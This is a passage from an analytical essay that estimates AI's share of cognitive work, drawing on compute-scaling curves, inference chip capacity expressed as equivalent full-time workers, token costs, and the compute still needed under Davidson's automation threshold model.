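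More compute probably improves reliability, but large gains require far more of it. In the Llama and Qwen families, tenfold more compute made the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If the chance of success falls with task length along METR's curve with k = 1, going from 50 to 80 percent reliability on the same task requires a horizon four times as long, which takes about 21 times the effective compute. Going from 50 to 99 percent takes about 25,000 times as much. Newer models have improved faster than this slope predicts, so these figures may overstate the compute needed, and the 99 percent figure is a very long extrapolation.

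METR designs its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained, so that the AI and the human start with the same information. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and on things colleagues know but never wrote down. A larger training run can't teach a model what one company decided in a meeting last week. The company has to give the model access to that information, and the model has to read it while working, which uses inference compute. Even access isn't always enough. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

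Slow adoption is one reason AI systems do less work in practice than in tests, and it is the reason that training compute affects least. Companies have to change software, move staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A more capable model may need fewer of these changes, but no experiment has measured how much a larger training run speeds up adoption. Davidson's threshold mostly avoids this problem because it allows companies a year to adapt.

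### From chips to AI workers

The chips available to run a model limit how much work it can do, even if it is capable of every job. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 processors sold by the end of 2025 could produce. These processors provide about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and that each user gets at least 35 output tokens a second.

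At that speed, an agent writes about a million tokens in an eight-hour day. Meta's employees averaged roughly the same amount in a month for which figures exist, if they used 25 input tokens for each output token, so it is a reasonable allowance for one worker's AI use. An agent can also run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. If the chips produce T output tokens a second, they supply the working hours of

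$$W = \frac{T}{35} \times \frac{168}{40}$$

full-time workers. The answer depends on how much the model has to read before it writes:

| Input for each 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Agents running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 720 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 60 million |

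Long inputs reduce the output of the same chips 40-fold, because the chips must do more arithmetic and fetch more stored text from memory for each new token. Agents on real projects need a lot of context, so the last row is the most relevant to automating jobs.

Capacity has grown since then. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity to run agents with long contexts grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold figure and attributes most of the increase to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By Epoch AI's model, one GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, mainly because of better memory and faster links between chips.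 The next generation should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain, so growth will probably slow.

At a growth rate of 4.6 times a year, capacity roughly doubles in six months, so the 60 million AI workers at the end of 2025 become about 130 million by mid-2026. Most chips are used for other purposes, including training. If a fifth of them served paying users, there would be about 26 million AI workers. This is an estimate of hours, and an agent may finish an hour's human work in minutes or spend a day on something a person would have abandoned. The frontier models may also need more compute per token than Kimi K2.6.

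These hours are already cheap. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With 25 input tokens for each output token, an eight-hour day that produces 1 million output tokens costs $240, or $30 an hour. If the model has already processed 85 percent of the input, and that text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the cost falls to about $11 an hour.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from planned memory shipments that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could do as many hours of work as 140 to 700 million full-time workers if they ran the best models, or 8 billion if they ran the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. If only a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading AI developers'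 revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by then. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or some of the chips will lack paying work, so computing power may stop being the main obstacle to automation while the models' abilities still limit it.

### Whether AI has passed the 20 percent mark

Judged by actual use, AI does less than 20 percent of cognitive work. Li and Bye's revenue trend implies that the leading developers were earning about $130 billion a year in October 2026. If all of this money bought work at 3 percent of its human cost, which is a very generous assumption, it would replace about $4.3 trillion of labour, a little under 9 percent of the roughly $50 trillion the world spends on labour each year. The true share is probably far lower, because much of the revenue pays for chat, assistance and failed attempts.

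Davidson's threshold concerns ability, and AI comes closer to it when judged by his definition of tasks it can "readily" perform. AI has probably not passed 20 percent yet, though there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that it has. Anthropic's work is close to the best case for AI because its staff are skilled, get early access to the strongest models and write a lot of code. If Claude led 26 percent of that work in August, AI would probably fall short of 20 percent across an ordinary mix of management, teaching, law and sales, even if employers had a year to adapt. AI's failures on Epoch AI's tasks also suggest that it is below the threshold. But models have improved since August, and Davidson counts tasks, so AI could pass 20 percent by doing parts of many jobs without being able to do all of any one job. A reasonable central guess is 10 to 15 percent.

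For AI to "readily automate" 20 percent of cognitive work, there must also be enough chips to replace everyone's time on those tasks. In the United States, a fifth of the hours of 100 million knowledge workers is equivalent to 20 million full-time jobs, which the 26 million AI workers of mid-2026 would just cover. The world as a whole is further from 20 percent by this stricter definition. If it has ten times as many knowledge workers, it would need 200 million AI workers, but the chips in the mid-2026 estimate would supply only about 130 million even if they all ran agents. Reaching 200 million would require work with shorter contexts, or agents that get more done in an hour than people do.

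The distance left to full automation depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose first that Davidson's effective FLOP gap is known, and use his model's spacing for tasks below 20 percent. The orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed are then:

| Share AI can readily perform now | Gap of 2 orders of magnitude | Gap of 4 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
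| 5% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

In Davidson's central estimate, going from systems that can do 20 percent of cognitive work to full automation takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 10 percent adds nearly one more. If today's best systems have an effective compute of about $10^{30}$ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, full automation would need $10^{34}$ FLOP if they can do 20 percent of the work and about $7 \times 10^{34}$ if they can do 10 percent.

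Suppose the requirement is known and lies midway between $10^{33}$ and $10^{34}$ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. The distance left is then 3.5 orders of magnitude, whatever share of tasks AI can do today. A share of 10 percent would change only the gap between partial and full automation, which would be about 2.9 orders of magnitude instead of 3.5. AI would then automate the remaining tasks in quicker succession once it passed the threshold for partial automation.
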